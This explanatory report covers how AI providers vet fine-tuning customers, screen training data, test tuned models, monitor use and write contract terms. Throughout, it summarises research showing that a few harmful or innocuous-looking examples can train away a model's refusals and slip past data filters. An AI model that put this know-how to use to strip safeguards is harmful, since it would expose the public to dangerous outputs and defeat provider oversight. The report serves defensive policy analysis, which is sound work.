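# Account vetting, usage policies and enforcement against fine-tuning abuse

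## Where a fine-tuning provider can refuse, watch or cut off a customer

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to change its behaviour. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers learned during its original training that shape what it writes. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, recommends fine-tuning for fixing the style or format of answers, or for getting a small, cheap model to do one job that would otherwise need a large one. OpenAI also points to privacy and cost, because a company can train on its own data once and stop pasting examples of it into every request.

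In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data and the provider trains and runs the resulting model on its own machines, so the customer doesn't need access to the weights. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon offered customers some way to fine-tune their models or had announced one.

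Their policy brief mostly covers what can go wrong with fine-tuning. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Further training can make a model comply with those requests, which is called harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the public service, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds the examples had not covered.

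A provider can counter fine-tuning abuse by changing how the model learns during training. It can also decide who may open an account, what the contract forbids, which models need approval and what happens to people who break the rules. These customer controls apply at specific points in the life of an account, as the example of an invented company shows.

### One customer, from sign-up to daily use

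Call the company Fernside: six people who answer email for veterinary clinics. Fernside wants a model that sorts messages by urgency and drafts replies in each clinic's tone. It is an established customer of OpenAI, which matters, because since 7 May 2026 OpenAI has accepted no tuning work from organisations that had never done any. (In April 2026 Microsoft was still adding to its own service.)

The owner signs up with an email address and gets an organisation account, which covers billing and access for all of Fernside's users, keys, jobs and models. OpenAI knows very little about Fernside at this point, but it can refuse customers by country. Even the free tier described in OpenAI's *Rate limits* is open only to users in places the company serves. OpenAI can also ask for identity verification to check that a real person or registered business is behind the account. Under OpenAI's *API Organization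 Verification*, the company may require this before it opens certain models or features. A business provides its legal name, address and a description of its activities or intended use, plus a registration number if asked. An individual shows a government ID, may also have to take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI can approve the submission, decline it or ask for more information, and a declined applicant keeps its existing access.

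Banks have a broader duty, called know your customer (KYC), to establish who a customer is and to keep assessing the risk they pose. A single ID check meets only the first part of that duty.

Fernside next buys $5 of credit, which puts it on the first paid tier, with a usage limit of $500 a month. Once its total purchases reach $500, the limit rises to $200,000. OpenAI sets rate limits by organisation and project, not by user, and gives protection against abuse as one reason for having them. The $5 payment screens out almost nobody, but the provider now has a payment method that worked and a cap on how much one account can do.

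Fernside's software accesses the account with an API key, a secret string. The key works for whoever holds it, so the provider can't see who is using it. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI bars customers from buying, selling or transferring keys.

Then Fernside builds its dataset. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with fifty, each pairing a prompt with the answer the customer wants. Staff could write the examples by hand or have a larger model draft them. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The guide presents distillation between OpenAI's own models as a routine way to build a dataset, but the services agreement forbids customers to use outputs to develop competing models, subject to a permitted exception.

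Once a customer uploads training data, the provider has all of it. OpenAI keeps training files and job records until the customer deletes them. Zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs, does not cover these files or records. Upload is also the first point at which a provider can refuse the job itself, not just the customer. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic screen for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data exceeds a set severity, the job fails before training starts. Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and does not charge for the job.

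If the data passes, Fernside's order becomes a tuning job, which is one training run together with its data, settings and resulting model. According to OpenAI's technical reference, *Fine Tuning*, a job's record includes the organisation that owns the job, the base model, the training file, the settings and a status, which moves from validating files through queued and running to succeeded, failed or cancelled. If the job succeeds, the record also includes the name of the tuned model, Fernside's private version. A provider that finds a tuned model misbehaving can use this record to trace it to an account and to the training file, unless the customer has deleted that file.

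The provider tests the model before Fernside can deploy it. OpenAI assesses each finished model in 13 categories, among them harassment, illicit advice, propaganda and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold, and if too many examples in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model and scores the replies against thresholds that customers cannot change. It keeps only the result, which is whether the model can be deployed. A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, suggests that such tests sometimes reject harmless work.

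When fine-tuning finishes, Fernside receives a model name to put in its requests, and the weights stay on OpenAI's machines. Fernside sends every clinic email to those machines and gets a draft reply back, just as it would with an untuned model, so OpenAI can monitor for abuse as long as anyone uses the model. In abuse monitoring, the provider logs customers' use and checks it for policy violations with automated classifiers and, in some cases, human reviewers. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and they may contain prompts, responses and classifier results.

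Customers approved for zero data retention can have their content left out of those logs. Ordinary chat requests qualify but tuning jobs do not, so the provider may hold a customer's tuning dataset while keeping no log of what the tuned model writes. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk.

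### Why reading the data is not enough

A provider can screen a customer's training data at upload, before any training happens, but this can miss abuse. The screen looks for harmful content in the examples, while the model's behaviour comes from training on all of them together. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute found that harmful intent need not show in any single example.

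Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the customer has no harmful intent. Henderson and colleagues also tuned models on popular, benign datasets that researchers use to improve general ability. Those models answered more harmful requests than before, though the damage was smaller than with deliberately chosen data. Even a perfect detector of harmful text would correctly pass such files, so a provider could find the problem only by examining the resulting model.

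The screen can also flag harmless data. Fernside's file may well mention overdoses and euthanasia, because its clients treat sick animals. Whether a line about a lethal dose is sinister depends on who is asking and why, which can't be determined from the line alone.

Testing the finished model can catch some of the harm that other checks miss, whether accidental or planned, because it examines the model's answers rather than the customer's motives. But the provider runs the test once, before release, with a limited number of prompts, and customers can later ask whatever they like. The provider can look for harm the test missed by monitoring daily use, for as long as it keeps the logs.

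### Identity, intent and behaviour

Who the customer is, what they intend and what the tuned model does are separate questions, though they are easily confused. Each needs its own evidence, and a firm answer to one may not answer the others.

The academics and industry researchers who ran the experiment with ten harmful examples meant it as a warning and put their names and universities on the result. An identity check would have correctly cleared them, but a test of their model should have failed it because it would help with malware.

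Henderson and colleagues imagine an accidental version, in which someone customises a model for a school app without realising that the tuning has removed its safeguards. Children get the unsafe model even though the company is real and means well. If someone instead steals Fernside's key, a stranger is using the account of a verified business with an honest purpose.

| Control | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
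|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Who the customer is | What they want, and who is holding the key today |
| Statement of intended use | What the customer says they intend | Whether the statement is true |
| Screening of training data | Intent, when the data is openly harmful | Harm that no single example shows |
| Test of the tuned model | What the model does on the test prompts | Other prompts, and whether any harm was deliberate |
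| Abuse monitoring | What the model does in use and, from the pattern of requests, what the customer may be after | Whatever the logs leave out |

Intent is the hardest of the three to assess because a provider can't observe it. The provider can ask about it and compare the answer with what it sees later. Intent matters less under the acceptable use policy, the part of the contract that lists what a customer may not do with the service. Microsoft applies the same prohibitions to tuned models as to their base models, so a customer who runs a forbidden service on a tuned model has broken the rules regardless of what they intended at the time of upload.

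For its riskiest models, a provider may want an approval programme, in which it reviews applicants before giving them a model, a feature or a looser safeguard. The review can cover an applicant's identity and stated purpose, but not the behaviour of the tuned model, which does not exist yet.

A provider's response should depend on what went wrong. Fernside's failed safety test calls for better data and another run, its stolen key for a new key, and a false business registration for closing the account. If a provider treats every failed test as proof of malice, it will remove honest customers. It will also miss dishonest customers if it treats a passport as proof of good behaviour.

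### Taking the model back

A provider can withdraw a hosted model after giving a customer access to it. Fernside has only the model's name and permission to call it, so it loses access to the tuned model if OpenAI closes the account. But a customer who has downloaded a model's weights keeps a working copy whatever happens to the account.

Henderson and colleagues argue in their brief that fine-tuning services make closed models nearly as risky as open ones, because customers can strip the safeguards from either just as cheaply. Their evidence on the cost of removing safeguards is strong. But even after the safeguards are gone, a closed model, unlike an open one, leaves a record with the provider and runs only while the provider allows it. They acknowledge that closed models may prove easier to defend, though customers would lose privacy if companies inspected all their data.

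How quickly a provider can cut off a customer depends on which contractual power it uses. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI can terminate for a material breach only if the customer fails to fix the breach within thirty days of written notice. Suspension is much faster, so it is the power that matters when a tuned model is already producing dangerous output. OpenAI may limit or suspend access when the law requires it, when the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or when a security emergency makes it necessary. It agrees to make reasonable efforts to give notice, but may skip the notice to the extent reasonably necessary. Once the agreement terminates, the customer's rights end immediately and OpenAI deletes the customer's content within thirty days, though it may keep abusive content where the law or safety requires.

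The provider can also fail a job or block one model without affecting the rest of Fernside's account. If one of Fernside's own users causes the trouble, OpenAI may ask Fernside to suspend that user, and may suspend the user itself if Fernside is slow to act.

A customer can lose access without having done anything wrong. OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account that seems to have been hijacked, to protect its owner. A fine-tuned model also stops working when OpenAI shuts down its base model. If Fernside built on GPT-4.1 mini, its model will stop working on 14 January 2027, the date OpenAI has set for that shutdown.

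Cutting off a customer's access does not erase what the model has already written or the customer's own copy of the training data. Someone with that file can open another account and run the same job again, which in the 2023 experiment would have cost another twenty cents. Revocation is therefore only as effective as the provider's ability to recognise a returning customer at sign-up, when it knows least about them.

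## From application forms to open sign-up, 2021 to 2024

When OpenAI launched its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model) in 2020, it limited access to customers and uses it had approved. According to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, applicants filled in a form about their background and reasons for wanting access, and the waiting list grew to tens of thousands of people. OpenAI dropped these requirements over the next two years. After that, providers mostly reserved application forms for their newest models and methods, and usually removed them within months.

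| Date | Model or method | Who could tune it |
|---|---|---|
| Around July 2021 | The three smaller GPT-3 models | Every customer with API access |
| Around July 2021 | Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model | Customers OpenAI chose from a form |
| December 2021 | GPT-3 | All API customers |
| August 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Developers, without applying |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | Active GPT-3.5 tuners who applied |
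| November 2023 | Custom versions of GPT-4 | Selected organisations with very large datasets |
| July 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon customers who asked and were accepted |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | All paying developers |
| November 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon's cloud customers generally |
| December 2024 | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Organisations accepted into a research programme |

### Reviewing products built on GPT-3

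In the early years, an approved customer needed a second approval before launching a product. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the company supported the proposed use, how risky the product was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They were especially wary of open-ended products, which would let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject.

Developers gave their company, website and LinkedIn profile on OpenAI's pre-launch review form. They also linked to a video of the product handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate, and described their precautions, such as content filters or human review. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information.

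OpenAI brought fine-tuning into this system around July 2021. Its *Fine-tuning Beta Release* let every API customer tune the smaller GPT-3 models but asked those who wanted Davinci to fill in a form. A reply in the forum thread *How to request DAVINCI fine-tuning beta?* suggested emailing OpenAI with a project idea. When a customer with an approved product asked whether adding a tuned model meant applying again, OpenAI answered that it wanted everyone to get in touch before going into production, partly to check on safety and to collect feedback. This review came after training and concerned the product, so a customer who tuned a model but never launched anything had little reason to go through it.

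That gap mattered less in 2021 than it would later. The GPT-3 models on offer were base models that OpenAI had not trained to refuse requests, so customers had no refusals to remove. But OpenAI's own *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) reported that fewer than 100 examples could shift a model towards chosen values, and that the method worked better on larger models. The paper presented the method as a way to make models behave well, but a customer could choose examples that taught a model different values.

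OpenAI (2021) dropped its API waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021. It credited progress with safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely, a free content filter, and its own reviews and monitoring. Less than a month later, it opened GPT-3 fine-tuning to all API customers, who could start a job with one command (OpenAI, *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application*, 2021). OpenAI did not discuss misuse in that announcement, and none of the safeguards it had cited in November dealt specifically with fine-tuning.

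Product review lasted another year. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that from 25 October 2022 developers could launch as soon as they had submitted their details, provided they followed the rules. OpenAI's shorter registration form required a two-sentence description and a screen recording of under two minutes, in which developers had to mention the capabilities they used, such as fine-tuning. On 9 November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring.

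In the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a customer quoted OpenAI's explanation that it expected monitoring to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". Monitoring is plausibly more effective, because a reviewer saw a short video and a list of promises, while monitoring covers what people do with the product afterwards. But OpenAI also gave up its routine record of what each customer had said they were building, which it could have compared with their later behaviour.

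### GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2023 findings

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22 August 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks*, 2023). OpenAI had trained this chat model to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning could now undo that training. Instead of requiring developers to apply, OpenAI checked their training data with its moderation software and a second system built on GPT-4. It said this was meant to preserve the original model's safety features.

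Tuning was also cheap. In OpenAI's example, training three times over on a file of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, would cost $2.40. By April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. Even 200,000 models would average nearly 900 a day since the launch. A team that had needed up to two business days per application could hardly have looked at each model.

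The experiment with ten harmful examples appeared in October 2023, within two months of the launch. Henderson and colleagues also ran a version with no explicitly harmful text in the training data. Content moderation tools did not flag this data, but 10 to 100 examples were enough to make the model answer a broad range of harmful requests. This result was more serious for OpenAI because it was relying on screening training data.

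### New gates for GPT-4 and Claude

In August 2023, OpenAI said that GPT-4 fine-tuning would arrive that autumn, but on 6 November it announced an experimental access programme (*New models and developer products announced at DevDay*, 2023). As "quality and safety" improved, developers actively fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would see an option in their accounts to apply.

OpenAI did not mention the October findings in explaining this decision. It explained only one reason at any length, a commercial one. Early results showed that tuning GPT-4 took more work to produce a meaningful gain than tuning GPT-3.5. The entry condition was also a weak check on customers, because anyone could meet it by using a service that was already open to all.

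OpenAI launched a much more selective scheme, the Custom Models programme, on the same day. A group of its researchers would train a version of GPT-4 for a single organisation and could change every step of the training process. Applicants needed billions of tokens of their own data. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a starting price of $2 million.

By April 2024 OpenAI had met dozens of customers to assess their needs, and it had added a smaller option in which its staff helped with the tuning. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, worked with OpenAI for several weeks on a model for customer service. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, supplied the equivalent of 10 billion tokens for a model of case law. OpenAI did not mention checking customers for bad intent. Still, an abuser would have had to pay a very large sum and then work alongside OpenAI's researchers for weeks.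 This was probably the strongest barrier to abuse in the period, though OpenAI could work this closely with very few customers.

Anthropic let customers fine-tune Claude only through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. At first they had to work with specialists through a custom model programme that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, ran for Claude from early 2024. In July 2024, AWS opened a preview of self-service fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model of that generation. Customers applied through their AWS account team or a support ticket, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024), which listed no selection criteria.

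That restriction lasted less than four months. Tuning became generally available on 1 November 2024, as AWS announced in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic had already assured customers in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that its tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 models' "low risk of harmful outputs".

OpenAI had meanwhile opened fine-tuning for a stronger model than the one it was restricting. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024), published on 20 August 2024, announced access for developers on every paid tier, after about two months of trials with a handful of trusted partners. Training cost $25 per million tokens, and each organisation got a million free tokens a day for the first month.

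OpenAI had changed its safety measures since GPT-3.5 Turbo and now said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored how customers used them. It kept the same arrangement when it let customers tune GPT-4o on images. Testing the tuned model is a sensible response to the 2023 findings. OpenAI again did not cite the research, so the research's influence is inferred from the timing and from how well the remedy fits the problem.

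In December 2024 OpenAI again used application forms, this time for access to a new method called reinforcement fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model works through a problem, a grader scores its answer, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to good scores. OpenAI recommended it for tasks whose answers are easy to check, in fields such as science, law and healthcare.

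TMTPOST's *OpenAI Launches Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program on Day Two of Presentation Series* (2024) reported that OpenAI invited research institutions, universities and businesses to apply to the programme. OpenAI wanted organisations that had complex tasks and would give feedback before the public release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*. It later opened the method more widely, on the condition that organisations verified their identity, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*.

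### The same weakness at three companies

By early 2025 customers could tune much more capable models than GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for tuning. FAR AI, the safety research organisation behind the paper, had found a similar weakness in GPT-4 more than a year earlier.

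They measured the models with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how specific and convincing a model's answers to harmful requests are. Before tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. After training on 5,000 examples each, all three scored above 80% and refused very little. OpenAI and Anthropic had filters to block harmful data before training and Google did not, but the results were much the same.

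For Claude, this result contradicts Anthropic's assurance, at least when a customer is trying to remove the safeguards. Anthropic may have meant ordinary business data, which the experiment did not test. The result also suggests that OpenAI's safety tests and monitoring did not yet stop determined customers. Murphy and colleagues concluded that developers should assess any tunable model as if it would help with every request to the best of its ability. On that view, a company takes on more risk when it lets the public fine-tune a stronger model, however well the original model refuses harmful requests.

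OpenAI later became more restrictive, introducing identity checks in April 2025 and closing its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026. It gave no reason for the closure in the notices it added to its old announcements.

### Is a tunable closed model as risky as an open one?

In a policy brief, Henderson and colleagues used the 2023 experiments to argue that fine-tuning makes closed models nearly as risky as open ones. They had direct evidence for the comparison, because the same experiment also worked on Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had released openly. OpenAI had argued that models such as GPT-3.5 were not high-risk if the provider banned high-risk uses, regularly assessed how people might misuse them and took reasonable precautions. That argument depends largely on the model refusing dangerous requests, which a tuned model may no longer do. Henderson and colleagues advised policymakers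 to worry less about whether a model is open or closed and more about overseeing how people use it, sharing information and reducing risks.

Refusals were only part of the original case for keeping models closed. In 2020 OpenAI also defended its API by arguing that a provider can change who has access if a model turns out to be harmful, which is impossible after an open release. That control extends to models customers have tuned. When OpenAI set 4 January 2024 as the date for switching off the original GPT-3 models, the shutdown included every model that customers had tuned on top of them.

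The protection from closing an account depends on the harm. A fraud ring that needs thousands of new messages a week loses its tool, but someone who wanted one set of dangerous instructions may already have them by the time the provider acts.

The provider also has to notice abuse in time. FAR AI's researchers kept access to the three closed models long enough to train them and score them on a benchmark. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks, and complained that developers "barely seem to be even trying" to defend tunable models. They did not expect such a filter to hold against more sophisticated attacks. Even so, only a hosted model lets the provider apply a filter that the customer can't remove, since anyone running downloaded weights can leave it out.

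So the brief's comparison was mostly accurate for tunable models as companies ran them in early 2025. Companies could revoke access, but this did little to stop a capable attacker. Closed models are safer to the extent that providers use their remaining control to check answers as the model produces them and cut off abusers before they get the answers they want.

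## What customer contracts say about tuned models, 2023 to 2026

Once almost anyone with a payment card could tune a model, providers had to move into the contract the conditions they had previously set through application forms. OpenAI's customers accept a main services agreement, usage policies and terms for particular services together. If these conflict, the service terms override the agreement, which overrides the usage policies.

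Each contract document has its own effective date. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's current main agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still in place in October. OpenAI put new usage policies into effect on 20 November 2026, but these may not bind every customer yet. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a company that signed its own order form generally keeps the policies in force at signing until it renews that form or signs a new one.

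### Which rules reach a tuned model

Microsoft explicitly states that its prohibitions apply to tuned models. OpenAI's usage policies cover them indirectly, because customers must follow the policies whenever they use its services, and tuned models run as part of those services. The May 2025 agreement also covers the model's output, so a customer who uses a tuned model's answers for a scam elsewhere still breaks the rules.

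Amazon's Responsible AI Policy, last updated on 13 January 2025, is also broadly worded. It covers AWS's AI services, features and functionality, including other companies' models (AWS, 2025). Fine-tuning is one of those features. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a model may also come with its seller's own licence, so a customer who tunes another company's model there may have to follow both the policy and the licence.

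Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, applies to generative AI in any Google product whose terms refer to the policy. It does not mention tuned models, but a customer who prompts one is still using generative AI in a Google product, so the policy should apply if the tuning product's terms refer to it.

Thinking Machines Lab is an AI company whose Tinker service lets customers tune open models and the company's own. The company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), revised on 10 January, apply one acceptable use policy to everything customers do on the service. Customers who tune another developer's open model must also follow that developer's licence, to which Thinking Machines is not a party. On 15 July the company issued a separate *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) for the models it makes available. This policy covers the weights and "any modified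 version", which plainly includes a tuned model. It also binds anyone who downloads the weights.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, as they stood in November 2026, have a clause on fine-tuning but no separate use policy for the resulting models, which fall under the general agreement. That agreement prohibits training, so without an exception a customer could breach it by using the tuning service. The clause permits training "solely for Customer's use of the Fine-Tuning Services", so a customer couldn't rely on it to train a separate model elsewhere. The clause doesn't address what happens to Claude's refusals.

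Google once had a similar ban. In March 2023, its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using the covered services to develop any machine learning models. By August 2023, OpenAI already let customers use its models' outputs to fine-tune other OpenAI models.

OpenAI's November 2026 policies cover training in much more detail, but they focus on distillation. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to write training data, score answers or select examples for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. The company's reason is that training on a model's outputs can pass on its abilities without its safeguards. Customers can also strip safeguards by tuning OpenAI's own models, but the detailed new rules don't address this, so it falls under the general ban on circumvention.

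### Do the terms forbid training away safeguards?

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) appeared on 14 November 2023, a month after the experiment with ten harmful examples. The terms listed seven restrictions, including bans on reverse engineering and on trading API keys. None of the seven banned bypassing safety measures, but customers also had to follow the separate usage policies.

By May 2025 OpenAI had added a ban on bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations for the Services". OpenAI kept the same words in its agreement for US federal buyers, which the government approved on 30 April 2026. The November 2026 usage policies also prohibit "circumventing our safeguards".

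Neither ban mentions fine-tuning. Someone who trains a model on harmful examples so that it will obey harmful requests has very probably broken both, because a trained refusal is ordinarily a safety mitigation. But the ban in the agreement is in a clause about disrupting the services and getting around rate limits, so a customer could argue that it protects the filters OpenAI runs around a model and not the refusals the model learned in training. OpenAI would probably win that argument against a deliberate abuser, though it could have avoided it by mentioning tuning in the clause.

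Google prohibits circumventing safety filters, for example by manipulating a model to contravene Google's policies. Harmful fine-tuning fits that example well, but the sentence containing it concerns "generating or distributing content" that facilitates circumvention, and someone who trains a model privately may have done neither. Google may also make exceptions for purposes such as education or science, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

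The Tinker terms of January 2026 barred customers from bypassing measures that restrict access to the service or copying of its content. A model's refusals do neither, so the terms were a poor fit for fine-tuning that removes them. The July policy comes much closer. Under it, customers must not "circumvent, disable, or remove measures implemented in the Model Materials", meaning the weights and related files, and harmful fine-tuning does this to refusals. If the two documents conflict over the use of a model, the July policy takes precedence.

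Even this clause is ambiguous. After the words about removing measures, it mentions using the model or developing services, and ends with the phrase "to engage in conduct or generate or manipulate content prohibited by this Model AUP". If that phrase applies only to the later items, any attempt to remove a safeguard is a breach. If it applies to the whole sentence, removing a safeguard is a breach only when the customer intends to do something else the policy forbids. A researcher who removes a model's refusals to study them would break the rule on the first reading but probably not on the second.

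### Who answers for the training data

Customers are, for the most part, responsible for the data they use to tune a model. OpenAI's customers are responsible for all their input and promise that they have the rights to it, and the agreement defines input broadly enough to include a training file. However, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, mention "the Input or fine-tuning files" as if these were two things, which leaves a little room to dispute whether a training file counts as input.

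Those service terms have no section on fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can affect who pays for a legal claim. OpenAI promises to cover a customer's costs if someone claims that a model's output infringes their intellectual property. The customer loses this protection if it had no right to use its tuning files or if it disabled OpenAI's safety features. The 2023 business terms had excluded any claim arising from a customer's own fine-tuning. The promise covers only copyright and similar claims, so it provides no remedy when a model gives dangerous instructions.

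Thinking Machines sets out the customer's duties in more detail, requiring that a dataset suit its purpose, comply with the law and respect other people's rights. The company accepts no responsibility for the creation of tuned models, and customers must cover its costs if their fine-tuning leads to a legal claim. Anthropic treats tuning data as the customer's content, so the general agreement's requirements for such content apply. AWS's *Responsible use*, a guide to Amazon's first-generation Nova models, describes safety as a responsibility that AWS shares with its customers.

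### May the provider inspect it?

OpenAI's 2023 customer contract allowed it to use customers' content to provide the service, obey the law and enforce its policies. By 2025 the contract also allowed use to prevent abuse, which helps a provider that screens training files because it can look for problems before anyone has broken a rule. Thinking Machines' contract has the clearest wording. It allows the company to review customers' content, by machine or by hand, to check compliance and for other safety purposes, but doesn't require it to. A customer whose dataset went through without comment would therefore struggle to argue that the company had approved it.

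In the 2025 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google promised more restraint, agreeing to use content uploaded for tuning only for that purpose. Read literally, the promise left staff little room to search the files for signs of abuse, although Google's other terms might have allowed it. In early 2025, FAR AI's researchers noted that Google had no data filter, which is consistent with the promise.

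Anthropic's access to customer data depends on where the customer buys Claude. When Amazon or Google hosts the model, Anthropic's technology does not give it access to the customer's data. The exception is for models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", whose use it may review for safety. Anthropic therefore cannot see the examples used to tune any other Claude model on Amazon Bedrock, even though they might undo the model's training to refuse.

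Amazon has moved towards more inspection. Its Nova guide states that Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts. In June 2026, according to ConductAtlas, AWS changed its service terms to let abuse detection involve Anthropic, with the customer's consent, and to let Bedrock keep prompts and answers from certain models for a limited time. ConductAtlas reports that a September revision kept the consent requirement. These changes concern daily use of the models more than training files.

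### Rules about names and keys

Some of the clauses most useful against abusers do not mention models. Tinker's customers may not hide their identity or misrepresent whom they work for. They may not buy, sell or transfer API keys without written consent. OpenAI bans all trade in keys and requires accurate account details.

A provider can prove a breach of these rules much more easily than an attempt to remove safeguards. Registering under a false company name breaks the contract even if the training file looks innocent. To prove that a customer meant to weaken a model's refusals, the provider would have to infer intent from training examples that may not reveal it.

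OpenAI extended this approach in November 2026 to businesses that pass on access to its models. A platform now needs approval before it lets third parties use the models directly. Fernside, the invented veterinary email company, would not need approval, since its clinics use the model only through Fernside's product. The rule gives OpenAI grounds to act against an unapproved reseller without first finding out what each of the reseller's customers did.

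### Grounds for suspension

Google and Amazon both describe talking to the customer before a suspension. In 2025, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* allowed authorised staff to assess flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. This applied only to some customers, and to Google's own language models on Vertex AI. The 2024 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to ask about a customer's use after its automated systems had found a possible violation.

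| Terms | Grounds for suspension | Notice or warning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Legal duty; risk of harm or liability; repeated or material policy violations | Reasonable efforts to notify, with a chance to fix the problem first |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Legal duty; any violation of the agreement or policies; security emergency | Reasonable efforts to notify, unless prior notice has to be skipped |
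| OpenAI for US federal buyers, April 2026 | Legal duty; security emergency | As in May 2025 |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | Failure to address the behaviour; recurring or severe abuse | Staff may contact the customer |
| Amazon Bedrock, 2024 | Customer unwilling or unable to comply | AWS may ask for information |
| Thinking Machines, January 2026 | Policy violation; security risk; possible fraud, liability or damage to systems | Reasonable efforts to notify in writing |

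OpenAI gave itself more freedom to suspend customers' access between 2023 and 2025. It no longer needs a repeated or serious policy violation, and no longer promises to try to let the customer fix the problem first. In return, it promises to make reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow, and to restore access once the customer has resolved the problem. According to ConductAtlas's automated summary, the 2026 agreement keeps the same three grounds.

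A "security emergency" is defined broadly as any use of the service that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, an infringement of someone's rights or legal liability, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI could therefore invoke it against a tuned model that turned out to be dangerous through no fault of the customer.

OpenAI gave federal agencies protections against suspension that ordinary customers, such as a small company that clicks "I agree," do not have. It cannot suspend an agency for a policy violation alone, and a suspension may last only as long as the problem reasonably requires.

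Thinking Machines offers customers notice in one clause, but another largely removes that protection by letting the company suspend or end access at any time without telling them. Losing access matters less for certain open models, because customers can download the tuned weights. Anthropic's service-specific terms contain no general suspension clause, only a rule that it may end a customer's place in its special access programmes.

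### A security firm's malware model

Suppose a security firm tunes a model to explain captured malware to its analysts, using several thousand descriptions of how malicious programs work, some of which include code. The tuned model does this job well, but it also refuses less than it used to and will now write working malware for anyone who asks. The 2023 experiments with harmless datasets make such an accident plausible.

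The firm may have broken Tinker's terms by uploading the file, because they forbid sending viruses or "other malicious code" through the service and make no exception for samples that defenders study. Uploading descriptions of the malware without the code would avoid the problem. OpenAI prohibits "malicious or abusive cyber activity", which hardly describes teaching analysts to recognise an attack. Both contracts also require the firm to have the rights to its data. Malware writers are unlikely to sue over unlicensed use of their code. Samples taken from the firm's clients' networks are a more practical worry, because it may need their permission to upload them.

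It is harder to settle whether the firm broke the rules by weakening the refusals. Thinking Machines forbids an *attempt* to remove safeguards, and this firm made no such attempt. Google's example of manipulating a model also suggests a purpose. OpenAI's clause does not mention intent, and a company can break a contractual promise by accident. But "bypass" normally describes a deliberate act, and it would be awkward to apply the word to a model that OpenAI had sold the training for and tested before release. So probably nobody is in breach at this stage.

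OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation but otherwise provides them "as is". Thinking Machines disclaims responsibility for how tuned models are made. Anthropic's fine-tuning clause would permit the firm's training, but it doesn't cover a tuned model that stops refusing harmful requests, which is left to the general agreement.

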